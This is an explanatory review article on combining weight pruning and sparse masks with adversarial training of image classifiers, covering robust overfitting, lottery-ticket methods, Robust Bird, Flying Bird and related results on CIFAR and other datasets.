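# Sparse training and pruning in adversarial training: fixed and evolving masks and the robust generalization gap

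## Adversarial training, its generalization gap and sparse masks

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier harder to fool. Before each update, the training procedure alters the images slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to help the network classify them correctly. The method works much better on training images than on new ones, a difference called the robust generalization gap. Sparse training, which removes most of a network's weights and trains the rest, was first developed to save memory and computation. Earlier studies combined the two methods either to use compression as a defence or to fit robust networks onto devices with little memory and computing power. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) aimed instead to narrow the gap, and reported that removing 80% or 90% of the weights does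 so while also reducing computation.

### Adversarial examples and how to train against them

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong after someone has changed it by an amount too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made such inputs in a single step. They computed the gradient of the loss (the number that measures how wrong the network's answer is) with respect to every pixel, kept only its sign, and moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss. In a well-known example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the network labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. Another of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

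Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change within the allowed bound that raises the loss most. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss under that change. The ℓ∞ constraint means that no pixel value may move by more than ε.

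Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack with a smaller step and pulls the change back inside the bound each time:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t},\, y)\big)$$

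Pixel values run from 0 to 255. With the common settings ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, each step moves a pixel by two levels, and the total change may never exceed eight. Suppose that the gradient is positive at three pixels, so that brightening each of them would raise the loss:

| Original pixel value | Change so far | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +3 | +5 | +5 |
| 60 | +7 | +9 | +8 |
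| 254 | 0 | +2 | +1 |

The first pixel stays within the bound. The second overshoots it, so the projection moves it back to the edge. The third is limited instead by the maximum pixel value of 255. Ten steps of two levels can move a pixel twenty levels, which is enough to cross the sixteen-level range from −8 to +8 from one edge to the other.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Because the conjecture remains unproven, later studies add tests such as AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that is usually stronger than PGD alone. Adversarial training with PGD, usually called PGD-AT, runs PGD on every batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals.

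### The gap in numbers

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack. Standard accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unmodified. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, in percentage points.

Some gap between training and test accuracy is normal in machine learning. Adversarial training is unusual because, after a certain epoch (one pass through the training set), robust accuracy starts to fall on the test set while it keeps rising on the training set. This late fall is called robust overfitting. Researchers measure it by comparing the best checkpoint, which is the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on a held-out validation set, with the final checkpoint, which is the version after the last epoch.

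Chen and colleagues trained a dense baseline, meaning a network that keeps all its weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Its accuracy on attacked test images fell from 51.10% at the best checkpoint to 43.61% at the final one, a drop of 7.49 points, or roughly 750 of the 10,000 test images. Standard accuracy, measured on clean images, rose from 81.15% to 83.38% over the same stretch, so it would not have revealed the decline.

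The robust generalization gap of this network was 38.82 points, very probably measured at the end of training. Adding the gap to the final robust test accuracy gives a robust training accuracy of 82.43%. Adding it to the best robust test accuracy would give almost 90%, which seems too high for a checkpoint from before the late stretch of fitting.

Chen and colleagues trained their sparse networks with the same recipe as this baseline. They set the ℓ∞ bound at 8/255 and the step size at 2/255, with 10 PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. They trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. They used a tenth of the training images as a validation set to choose the best checkpoint, and measured accuracy on the official test set. Besides CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100 and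 Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes, and a second architecture, VGG-16. Their tables give single values without error bars, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence.

### How the problem came to light

Researchers had observed the gap before anyone studied the late fall in robust test accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was nearly perfect on the training set but only 47% on test images, about 50 points lower. It scored about 87% on clean test images, so the failure was specific to robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gap was small and robust accuracy was near 90%.

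Their explanation was a shortage of data, and they proved a version of it for a toy problem with two classes, where each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs in one class are scattered around a mean vector θ* of length √d, and inputs in the other around −θ*, with noise of about d^(1/4) on each number. Using a single labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier is enough to achieve an ordinary error of at most 1%.

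A single training example is not enough under attack, as a rough calculation shows. An attacker who may shift every coordinate by ε can lower the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. One example consists mostly of noise, so that sum is about d · d^(1/4), while the useful signal (the product of the weights with θ*) is only about d. The attack therefore succeeds unless ε is below roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the signal outweighs the attack once n reaches about ε²√d.

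Schmidt and colleagues also proved that this need for extra data is nearly unavoidable. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm misclassifies nearly half of the attacked inputs. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as much data, up to a logarithmic factor. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, √d is about 55, but photographs do not follow the theorem's Gaussian model, and the theorem does not specify its constants.

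The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the task. In a second toy model, every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need far more examples for robustness, but rounding each perturbed value back to +1 or −1 removes the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues offered this as a reason MNIST is easy, since its pixels are almost all black or white.

The lower bound in the first model holds for any learner, so where such a bound applies, no choice of weights to remove can raise robust test accuracy above the limit set by the training data. Removing weights can still narrow the robust generalization gap by lowering accuracy on the training set.

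A lack of data explains why robust test accuracy is low. It does not by itself explain why further training should make it lower, which is what Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, discovered. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and followed the test error to the end. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, robust test error fell to 43.2%. Then it climbed, and training ended at 51.4%. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table converts their errors under ℓ∞ attacks into robust accuracies:

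| Dataset | Bound | Best (%) | Final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

"Best" here means the highest accuracy on the test set, which makes the figure slightly too high. But when Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint for a smaller network using 1,000 held-out validation images, it came within 0.2 points of the one chosen on the test set. Keeping an early checkpoint is also the simplest remedy, and in their experiments it matched most of the newer training algorithms.

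They ruled out several easy explanations for the decline. With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust accuracy changed more smoothly but reached a lower peak and still fell afterwards. TRADES, a rival training method with a different loss, also got worse, with robust test error rising from 44.1% to 50.6% when they trained it to convergence.

Rice and colleagues varied the width of a residual network and found that robust accuracy fell late in training at every width, while the best robust accuracy kept improving as the network grew. They also tried an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the summed absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them towards zero. With the penalty, robust accuracy peaked at 51.4% and ended at 47.0%; without it, the best checkpoint of the same architecture had reached 53.3%. Neither result suggests that using a smaller network is enough to prevent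 the late fall.

### Where the problem stands

Recent studies still find robust overfitting. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a close relative of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. The later decline was severe at the usual perturbation bound of 8/255 and mild at 2/255. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured a drop in robust accuracy from 48.01% to 44.90% for plain PGD training. This is less than half the drop in Chen and colleagues' baseline, but Hou and colleagues used a much weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), among other differences, so the size of the drop is comparable only within one study. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls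 robust overfitting a "central failure mode" and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial relief.

The cause is still in dispute. Wei and colleagues propose that it lies in features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps to tell a truck from a frog, but it also raises the network's score for "automobile", which increases the loss when each label names exactly one class. Once the training loss is low, the easiest way to lower it further is to stop relying on wheels and memorise individual images along with their perturbed versions. They tested this idea by measuring how similar the evidence for different classes was on attacked test images. Across several datasets, architectures and attack norms, the similarity rose until the best checkpoint and then declined. This evidence is a correlation, which they supplement with a proof for a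 synthetic model. The explanation also fits the known benefit of soft labels, which spread some probability over related classes. In earlier work that Wei and colleagues cite, such labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

The data argument has held up rather well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in theory, robust learning can need arbitrarily more samples than ordinary learning. In practice, the methods at the top of the public robustness rankings add large amounts of synthetic images and use bigger networks, and Hou and colleagues regard this dependence as an obstacle to further progress. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier scaling work on CIFAR-10, in which robustness grows with model and dataset size towards a plateau near 90%. The plateau exists partly because some attacked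 images fool people too. Sparse training, by contrast, adds no images and uses fewer weights.

### Masks, fixed and evolving

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. The network multiplies each weight by its entry, so a zero removes the weight and a one keeps it. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, so a network with p weights and sparsity s keeps p · (1 − s) of them, rounded to a whole number. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark of the field, describes the task as finding the mask that gives the lowest loss while keeping this many weights.

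Ten weights at 80% sparsity make this concrete. Two weights survive, and a common rule keeps those with the largest absolute values:

| Weight number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.9 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.4 |
| Starting mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask after one rewiring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

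Static sparsity keeps the starting mask throughout adversarial training, so weights 1 and 7 continue to change in value while the other eight remain at zero. Dynamic sparsity changes the mask during training. If weight 1 shrinks to 0.1, for example, the algorithm may remove it and restore weight 4, as in the last row. Sparsity stays at 80%, but over many such exchanges far more than two of the ten weights are trained at some point.

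A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, too many to test every subset that could be kept, so every practical pruning method chooses weights by a rule of thumb. The methods differ in which rule they use and when they apply it. Of the 26 methods for robust networks that Piras and colleagues classify, 15 prune a network after adversarial or ordinary training and then train it further, six choose the mask before the main training, and five change it during training.

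Removing weights might help because a smaller network has less room to memorise training images and their perturbed versions. It might equally hurt, because a boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side can be far more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

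## Fixed masks: choosing the weights before adversarial training

A fixed mask has to be good from the start, but the initial weights are random, so their sizes don't indicate which ones the network will need. Robust Bird, the static method of Chen and colleagues, first trains the network on ordinary images for a few epochs to find which weights grow large. It then resets the weights to their random starting values, removes all but those that grew large, and begins adversarial training. The method builds on two findings about ordinary training, known as lottery tickets and early-bird tickets.

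### Lottery tickets and early-bird tickets

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in about as many steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they stored the initial weights, trained the network to convergence, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their stored values and trained again. The subnetwork did worse when they kept the mask but drew new random values, so the starting values matter as well as the mask.

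The search takes a lot of compute because every round is a full training run. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, the network passes 80% sparsity after eight rounds and 90% after eleven.

Ye and colleagues argued in 2019 that winning tickets do not exist under adversarial training, based on experiments on MNIST. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, attributed this result to the size of the network. They repeated the experiment on a network with two convolutional layers at 80% sparsity, and the pruned network put every digit in the same class, with an accuracy of 11.42%. With the much larger VGG-16, they found winning tickets on the same dataset.

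Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, blamed the pruning rule instead. Ye and colleagues had pruned layer by layer, which can turn a small layer into a bottleneck, so Wang and colleagues ranked the weights of the whole network together. On CIFAR-10, their VGG-16 tickets reached 45.16% robust accuracy at 80% sparsity and 45.15% at 90%, slightly above the dense network's 44.68%. Their ResNet-18 tickets can fairly be called "winning" up to about 80% sparsity. Robust accuracy fell from 49.40% in the dense network to 48.19% at 80% sparsity and 47.36% at 90%, and at 90% standard accuracy also dropped, from 82.84% to 70.29%.

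Early-bird tickets avoid most of the computation needed to find a mask. Haoran You and colleagues observed in 2020 that which weights are largest changes little after the first few epochs of ordinary training, so one can prune once, early, and skip the repeated full runs. Wang and colleagues trained for only one epoch before each round of pruning, and their tickets suggest that something similar holds under adversarial training.

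### Robust Bird step by step

Chen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Store the random initial weights.
2. Train the full network for one epoch on unmodified images.
3. Make a mask that removes the smallest weights, up to the target sparsity. The network itself stays dense for now.
4. Compare this mask with the one from the previous epoch and add the distance between them to a queue, which holds only the latest few distances.
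5. Go back to step 2 unless every distance in the queue is below 0.1.
6. Reset the weights to their stored initial values, apply the last mask and run PGD-AT without changing the mask.

Because of the reset, the mask is the only thing that passes from ordinary training to adversarial training.

The distance in step 4 is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two lists differ. A raw count could fall below 0.1 only by being zero, so the threshold makes sense only for a fraction, most naturally the count divided by the number of weights. Take a toy network of 30 weights at 80% sparsity, which keeps six of them, and a queue that holds two distances:

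| Epoch | Weights kept | Positions that changed | Distance | Queue | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 7, 12, 18, 24, 29 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3, 7, 12, 15, 21, 26 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| 3 | 3, 7, 12, 15, 22, 30 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.20, 0.13 | no |
| 4 | 3, 7, 12, 15, 22, 28 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.13, 0.07 | no |
| 5 | 3, 7, 12, 15, 22, 28 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07, 0.00 | yes |

Each exchange counts twice in the distance, once for the weight that leaves the mask and once for the weight that enters. At epoch 4 the newest distance is small enough to stop the search, but the older distance of 0.13 is still in the queue, so the search continues for another epoch. The queue thus prevents the search from ending after a single epoch in which the mask changes little.

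With this definition, the test becomes easier to pass as sparsity rises. If a fraction r of the kept weights changes between two epochs at sparsity s, the distance is 2r(1 − s). A distance of 0.1 means that a quarter of the kept weights changed at 80% sparsity, half at 90%, and all at 95%. Two unrelated random masks at 95% sparsity would differ by 0.095 on average and would usually pass. Chen and colleagues do not state how they scale the distance or how long the queue is. If they divide by the total number of weights, then at 95% sparsity the search ends once the queue is full, whether or not the mask has settled.

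### Other rules for choosing the weights

Chen and colleagues compared Robust Bird with six other rules. The most similar is one-shot magnitude pruning (OMP), which trains the dense network to the end and then removes the smallest weights in a single step. The computation they report for OMP equals that of a complete adversarial training run of the dense network plus one of the sparse network, so its masks evidently came from adversarial training. Robust Bird therefore differs from OMP by stopping the dense training early and using unmodified images.

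SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow choose the mask at initialization. SNIP runs some training images through the untrained network and multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The absolute value of the product estimates how much removing the weight would change the loss. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.03 and is more likely to be kept, even though it is smaller.

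GraSP instead scores weights by how removing them affects the gradient of the pruned network. A large gradient means that the first training steps will reduce the loss quickly, so GraSP keeps the weights whose removal would shrink it most. SynFlow needs no images, only an all-ones input. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, passes this input through the network, and scores each weight by how much of the resulting signal flows through it. It prunes in many small rounds, recomputing the scores each time, which keeps it from removing every weight in a layer.

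Random pruning removes weights by chance. Ideal Gas Quotas (IGQ) also does this within each layer, but it first sets how many weights each layer keeps, using a formula adapted from the physics of gases.

### How the rules compare on CIFAR-10

All these masks went through the same adversarial training on ResNet-18. The table gives robust test accuracy at the best and final checkpoints and the robust generalization gap, as Chen and colleagues report them:

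| Method | Best, 80% | Final, 80% | Gap, 80% | Best, 90% | Final, 90% | Gap, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pruning | 49.32 | 43.97 | 25.70 | 47.09 | 44.97 | 15.11 |
| OMP | 50.16 | 45.02 | 28.38 | 49.31 | 46.11 | 19.05 |
| SNIP | 50.46 | 46.44 | 25.24 | 49.49 | 47.85 | 16.20 |
| GraSP | 50.16 | 45.31 | 26.28 | 48.56 | 46.80 | 16.80 |
| SynFlow | 51.17 | 46.91 | 24.66 | 50.08 | 48.02 | 14.68 |
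| IGQ | 51.12 | 46.74 | 25.41 | 49.74 | 48.05 | 15.95 |
| Robust Bird | 50.18 | 46.10 | 23.37 | 49.09 | 46.56 | 16.62 |

The dense baseline had 51.10%, 43.61% and a gap of 38.82 points. Every rule narrows that gap by at least 10 points at 80% sparsity and at least 19 at 90%. The rules differ from one another by about five points at most, so the gap depends far more on how many weights are removed than on which ones.

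Chen and colleagues' conclusion that Robust Bird has the best robust generalization of the static pruning methods holds at 80% sparsity but not at 90%, where SynFlow, random pruning, IGQ and SNIP all have narrower gaps. SynFlow and IGQ also have higher robust test accuracy than Robust Bird at both sparsity levels and both checkpoints, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage in accuracy.

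Other experiments also suggest that the 80% result for Robust Bird is an exception. The same comparison covered CIFAR-10 at 95% sparsity, CIFAR-100, and VGG-16 on both datasets. SynFlow had a narrower gap than Robust Bird in all seven of these settings and higher final robust accuracy in six. SynFlow also chooses its mask without any training.

Robust Bird has a clearly narrower gap than OMP at both sparsity levels, and its final robust accuracy is higher by 1.08 points at 80% sparsity and 0.45 at 90%. But their best robust accuracies are practically equal, and at 80% sparsity OMP has the higher standard accuracy at the best checkpoint, 79.80% against 78.46%. These results contradict Chen and colleagues' claim that Robust Bird beats OMP "in terms of all measurements". They better support the finding that a few epochs of ordinary training produce a mask about as good as one from a complete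 adversarial run.

The gap alone is a poor way to rank masks. At 90% sparsity, random pruning has the second-narrowest gap in the table but the lowest robust accuracy at both checkpoints. A small dense network with the same number of weights has an even narrower gap, but its accuracy at the best checkpoint is also low. IGQ also removes weights at random within each layer, yet its best robust accuracy is 2.65 points higher than random pruning's at this sparsity, so a mask's quality may depend largely on how many weights each layer keeps.

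The fixed masks improve the final checkpoint, but they do not outperform the best dense checkpoint. At 80% sparsity, SynFlow and IGQ match the best dense checkpoint; their leads of 0.07 and 0.02 points are too small to be meaningful in single runs. At 90%, every method falls below it. Robust Bird is 0.92 points below it at 80% and 2.01 points below at 90%.

### Should the mask come from standard or adversarial training?

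Robust Bird takes its mask from a network with almost no robustness, which seems an odd place to look for one. Chen and colleagues tested the choice on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. They searched for masks with standard training, with ten-step PGD adversarial training, and with Fast AT, a cheaper form of adversarial training that uses one attack step. They then trained all the resulting subnetworks adversarially. The robust test accuracies were:

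| Source of the mask | Best, 90% | Final, 90% | Best, 95% | Final, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25.83 | 23.40 | 24.77 | 24.12 |
| PGD adversarial training | 25.34 | 22.96 | 24.44 | 23.77 |
| Fast AT | 25.15 | 22.88 | 23.50 | 22.46 |

The mask from standard training has the highest robust accuracy in every column, though it leads the PGD mask by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. At 90% sparsity it also has the narrowest gap, 18.37 points against 20.03 for the PGD mask and 20.23 for the Fast AT mask. However, its standard accuracy at the best checkpoint for that sparsity is 49.35%, lower than the PGD mask's 52.01%.

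Chen and colleagues report a second result for Robust Bird on the same dataset and network at 90% sparsity, in a comparison of pruning methods. Its best robust accuracy there is 24.65% and its gap is 16.14 points. This should be the same configuration as the first row of the table, yet the two results differ by 1.18 points in accuracy and 2.23 in the gap, more than the difference between the standard and PGD masks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a mask from standard training is better than one from adversarial training, though it is good evidence that it is no worse.

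Chen and colleagues explain the advantage by arguing that standard training develops the network's important connections sooner, so an early mask captures more of them. They support this with a plot in which standard test accuracy rises much faster under standard training than under the other two. But standard training optimizes for standard accuracy, so the plot would look much the same even if the masks matured at equal speed.

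Speed also doesn't explain the OMP results. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, the OMP masks reached 21.38% robust accuracy, compared with 22.96% for Robust Bird, even though the connections had a complete adversarial run to develop. This may be because such a long run overfits, so that some of the largest weights serve to memorise training images. Nobody has tested this in this setting. A direct test would compare masks taken after 5, 20 and 100 epochs of adversarial training to see whether they improve and then get worse.

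The shortfall of Fast AT may have little to do with its attack. Chen and colleagues found that masks from standard and PGD training were more similar in structure to each other than to masks from Fast AT. They suggested that the learning rate was responsible, since they cut it in steps for standard and PGD training but used a cyclic schedule for Fast AT. Because the schedule changed along with the attack, comparing Fast AT with the other methods cannot separate the effect of the schedule from that of the attack.

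Li and colleagues had earlier found that the network that supplies the mask does not have to be strongly robust. They trained one with a single-step attack, and it correctly classified 89% of images under that attack but only 0.4% under 20-step PGD. Its mask still did almost as well in later PGD training as a mask from a PGD-trained network, and both did better than a pruned network with fresh random weights. Li and colleagues also tried a mask from ordinary training, but they claim an advantage over fresh random weights only for the two masks from adversarially trained networks.

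Li and colleagues called their subnetworks boosting tickets because the aim was faster training. They pruned once, at 80% sparsity, and found that using a small learning rate during the search made the subnetwork learn faster. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a boosting ticket reached a robust accuracy of 45.73% in a 60-epoch run, while the dense network reached 44.78% in 100 epochs. With a much larger wide residual network, the ticket reached 50.37% after 40 epochs, compared with 50.07% for ordinary adversarial training, and the whole procedure took about half the time. Li and colleagues report the best test accuracy of each run. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues report the robust generalization gap, so the results don't establish whether either study's tickets overfit less than a dense network.

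Adversarial training has the advantage when the subnetwork keeps its trained weights. *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training* (2022) took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, adapted them to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested how sparse a subnetwork could become and still match the full pre-trained model in both standard and robust accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the limit was 73.79% sparsity after standard pre-training and 83.22% after adversarial pre-training. For CIFAR-10, the limits were 89.26% and 91.41%, respectively. This result and Robust Bird's can both be right, because pre-trained weights carry features from one task to the next, whereas Robust Bird discards its trained weights.

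### Adversarial winning tickets: copying the dense network

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, also choose the mask before training, but they look for a sparse network whose outputs will follow those of the dense network throughout adversarial training. Two networks will do this if they begin with the same outputs and respond in the same way to each update. Shi and colleagues describe the response with what they call the mixed tangent kernel:

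$$\Theta(X,\tilde X)=\nabla_\theta f(X)\,\nabla_\theta f(\tilde X)^{\top}$$

Here f is the network's output, X the clean images and X̃ their attacked versions. Each entry measures how far an update on one attacked image moves the output for one clean image. In a linear model with three weights, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input. For a clean input (1, 2, 0.1) and an attacked input (1.1, 1.9, 0.2), the kernel is 1.1 + 3.8 + 0.02 = 4.92. Removing the third weight lowers it to 4.90 and hardly changes how the model learns, while removing the second lowers it to 1.12.

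The search minimizes the difference between the dense and sparse networks (the latter marked s) at initialization, for N training images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\big\|f(\tilde X)-f^{s}(\tilde X^{s})\big\|^2+\frac{\gamma^2}{N^2}\big\|\Theta(X,\tilde X)-\Theta^{s}(X,\tilde X^{s})\big\|_F^2$$

The first term compares the outputs on attacked images, the second compares the kernels, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so Shi and colleagues train a temporary copy of the weights on this objective and periodically reset the mask to keep the largest weights in the copy. They then discard the copy, apply the mask to the original random weights and train the masked network adversarially.

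They also prove that the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs stays below 4(α + 4Cε)² during training, provided the networks are fully connected and sufficiently wide and smoothness conditions hold. Here α² is the smallest value the search objective can reach, ε is the size of the attack, and the constant C depends on how sharply the networks' outputs vary with the input. Even when α is small, the bound may be loose because the term with ε remains.

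On MNIST, with a simple fully connected network that kept 1.8% of its weights, the method reached a robust accuracy of 78.66%. An earlier method of repeated adversarial training and pruning reached only 38.23%, though its standard accuracy was higher (92.67% against 87.69%). On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, Shi and colleagues used only the diagonal of the kernel to save computation, and robust accuracy was 46.68% at 90% sparsity and 45.87% at 95%. They compare these results with the winning tickets of Wang and colleagues, but appear to have swapped the older figures, listing 40.10% at 90% sparsity and 45.15% at 95%, the reverse of the original. With the original figures, their method leads by about 1.5 points at 90% and 5.8 at 95%.

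Shi and colleagues plot accuracy on training and test images but don't report the gap between the two as a number. They aim to make a sparse network copy the dense one, which works against narrowing the gap, because a perfect copy would overfit just as much.

### Robust scratch tickets: a mask without trained weights

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained only the mask and left the network's weights at their random initial values. They gave each weight a score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each forward pass. They attacked the images with seven-step PGD, then adjusted the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss.

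On CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, a ResNet-18 found in this way came within 2.08 points of the adversarially trained dense network in robust accuracy and within 2.43 points in standard accuracy. A wide residual network at 90% sparsity reached 51.39% robust accuracy, which Fu and colleagues compare with 50.48% for a ticket from Li and colleagues at 80% sparsity. These figures are averages over three runs, so they are more reliable than most in this field. When Fu and colleagues then trained the surviving weights adversarially, with between 1% and 20% of the weights left, robust accuracy changed by between −0.22 and +3.52 points. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore provide most of the robust accuracy gained from adversarial training, provided that the search for the mask is itself adversarial.

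Fu and colleagues also searched for masks inside networks that they had already trained. Masks from adversarially trained networks gave the highest robust accuracy, followed by masks from random networks and then masks from normally trained networks. Chen and colleagues found the reverse order, but Robust Bird resets the source network's trained values before adversarial training begins, whereas Fu and colleagues keep those values under the mask. Values from ordinary training are fragile. In Fu and colleagues' measurements, a little random noise in the image changed the last convolutional layer's output far more in a normally trained network than in an adversarially trained one. Their main comparisons cover only test accuracy, so they do not show whether a network that can learn only its mask has a smaller robust generalization gap.

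## Evolving masks: removing and regrowing weights during adversarial training

A weight left out of a fixed mask stays out throughout adversarial training, even if it would later have proved useful. Dynamic sparsity allows such weights to be restored. Flying Bird, the dynamic method of Chen and colleagues, applies a well-known dynamic sparsity algorithm to adversarial training.

### SET and RigL

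Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), which Mocanu and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts from a random sparse mask. At regular intervals, it removes the weights closest to zero, which contribute least to the output, and activates the same number of others at random. Most of these random picks are poor, but their weights tend to stay small, so a later update removes them.

In 2020, Utku Evci and colleagues introduced RigL in *Rigging the Lottery*. RigL restores the removed weights with the largest absolute gradients instead of choosing them at random. A removed weight has the value zero, but the loss still has a gradient with respect to it, which measures how fast the loss would change if the weight moved away from zero. One small step of gradient descent on a weight with gradient g lowers the loss by about ηg², where η is the learning rate, so restoring the weights with the largest gradients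 should reduce the loss fastest.

That promise is estimated from a single batch of images. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Balance is Essence*, measured gradients in networks trained with SET and RigL at sparsities from 0 to 95%. The sparser the network, the more the gradient varied from batch to batch and the less it resembled earlier gradients. A weight that looks promising in one batch may therefore be of little use.

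### Flying Bird step by step

Flying Bird follows RigL's rule, but computes the gradients on attacked images:

1. Set the number of weights in each layer with the IGQ formula and choose the weights within each layer at random.
2. Run PGD-AT for 2,000 iterations, one batch each.
3. Remove a share k of the remaining weights, starting with the smallest absolute values.
4. Restore the same number of missing weights, choosing those with the largest absolute gradients and starting them at zero.
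5. Lower k and return to step 2.

Holding out a tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves about 352 batches per epoch, or about 70,400 over a 200-epoch run. Updating the mask every 2,000 iterations gives roughly 35 updates, one every five or six epochs.

The share k starts at 50% and declines along a cosine curve. If the curve reaches zero at the end of training, at iteration T, then

$$k(t)=\frac{0.5}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

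The share is still 25% at epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops, and about 7% at epoch 150, when the learning rate drops again. Most of the rewiring therefore happens before robust overfitting sets in. The shares add up to about 8.5 over the whole run, so the algorithm replaces the equivalent of the sparse network eight or nine times, though it probably removes and regrows many weights more than once.

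The following toy network has ten weights, four of them active. With k at 50%, the update exchanges two:

| Weight | Value before | Gradient | What happens | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | removed | 0.02 | stays out | – |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.01 | stays in | 0.42 |
| 3 | removed | −0.30 | returns | 0 |
| 4 | removed | 0.05 | stays out | – |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.04 | leaves | – |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.01 | stays in | 0.61 |
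| 7 | removed | 0.11 | stays out | – |
| 8 | removed | −0.07 | stays out | – |
| 9 | 0.08 | −0.02 | leaves | – |
| 10 | removed | 0.19 | returns | 0 |

Removing a weight of value w and gradient g changes the loss by about −wg, which is an increase of 0.0012 for weight 5 and 0.0016 for weight 9. Restoring weights 3 and 10 at zero leaves the output unchanged. At a learning rate of 0.1, the next plain gradient step moves weight 3 to 0.03 and weight 10 to −0.019, which lowers the loss by about 0.009 and 0.0036. Both weights are still tiny, but they have 2,000 iterations to grow before the next mask update compares them with the others. A mask update that came too soon would remove them before they could grow.

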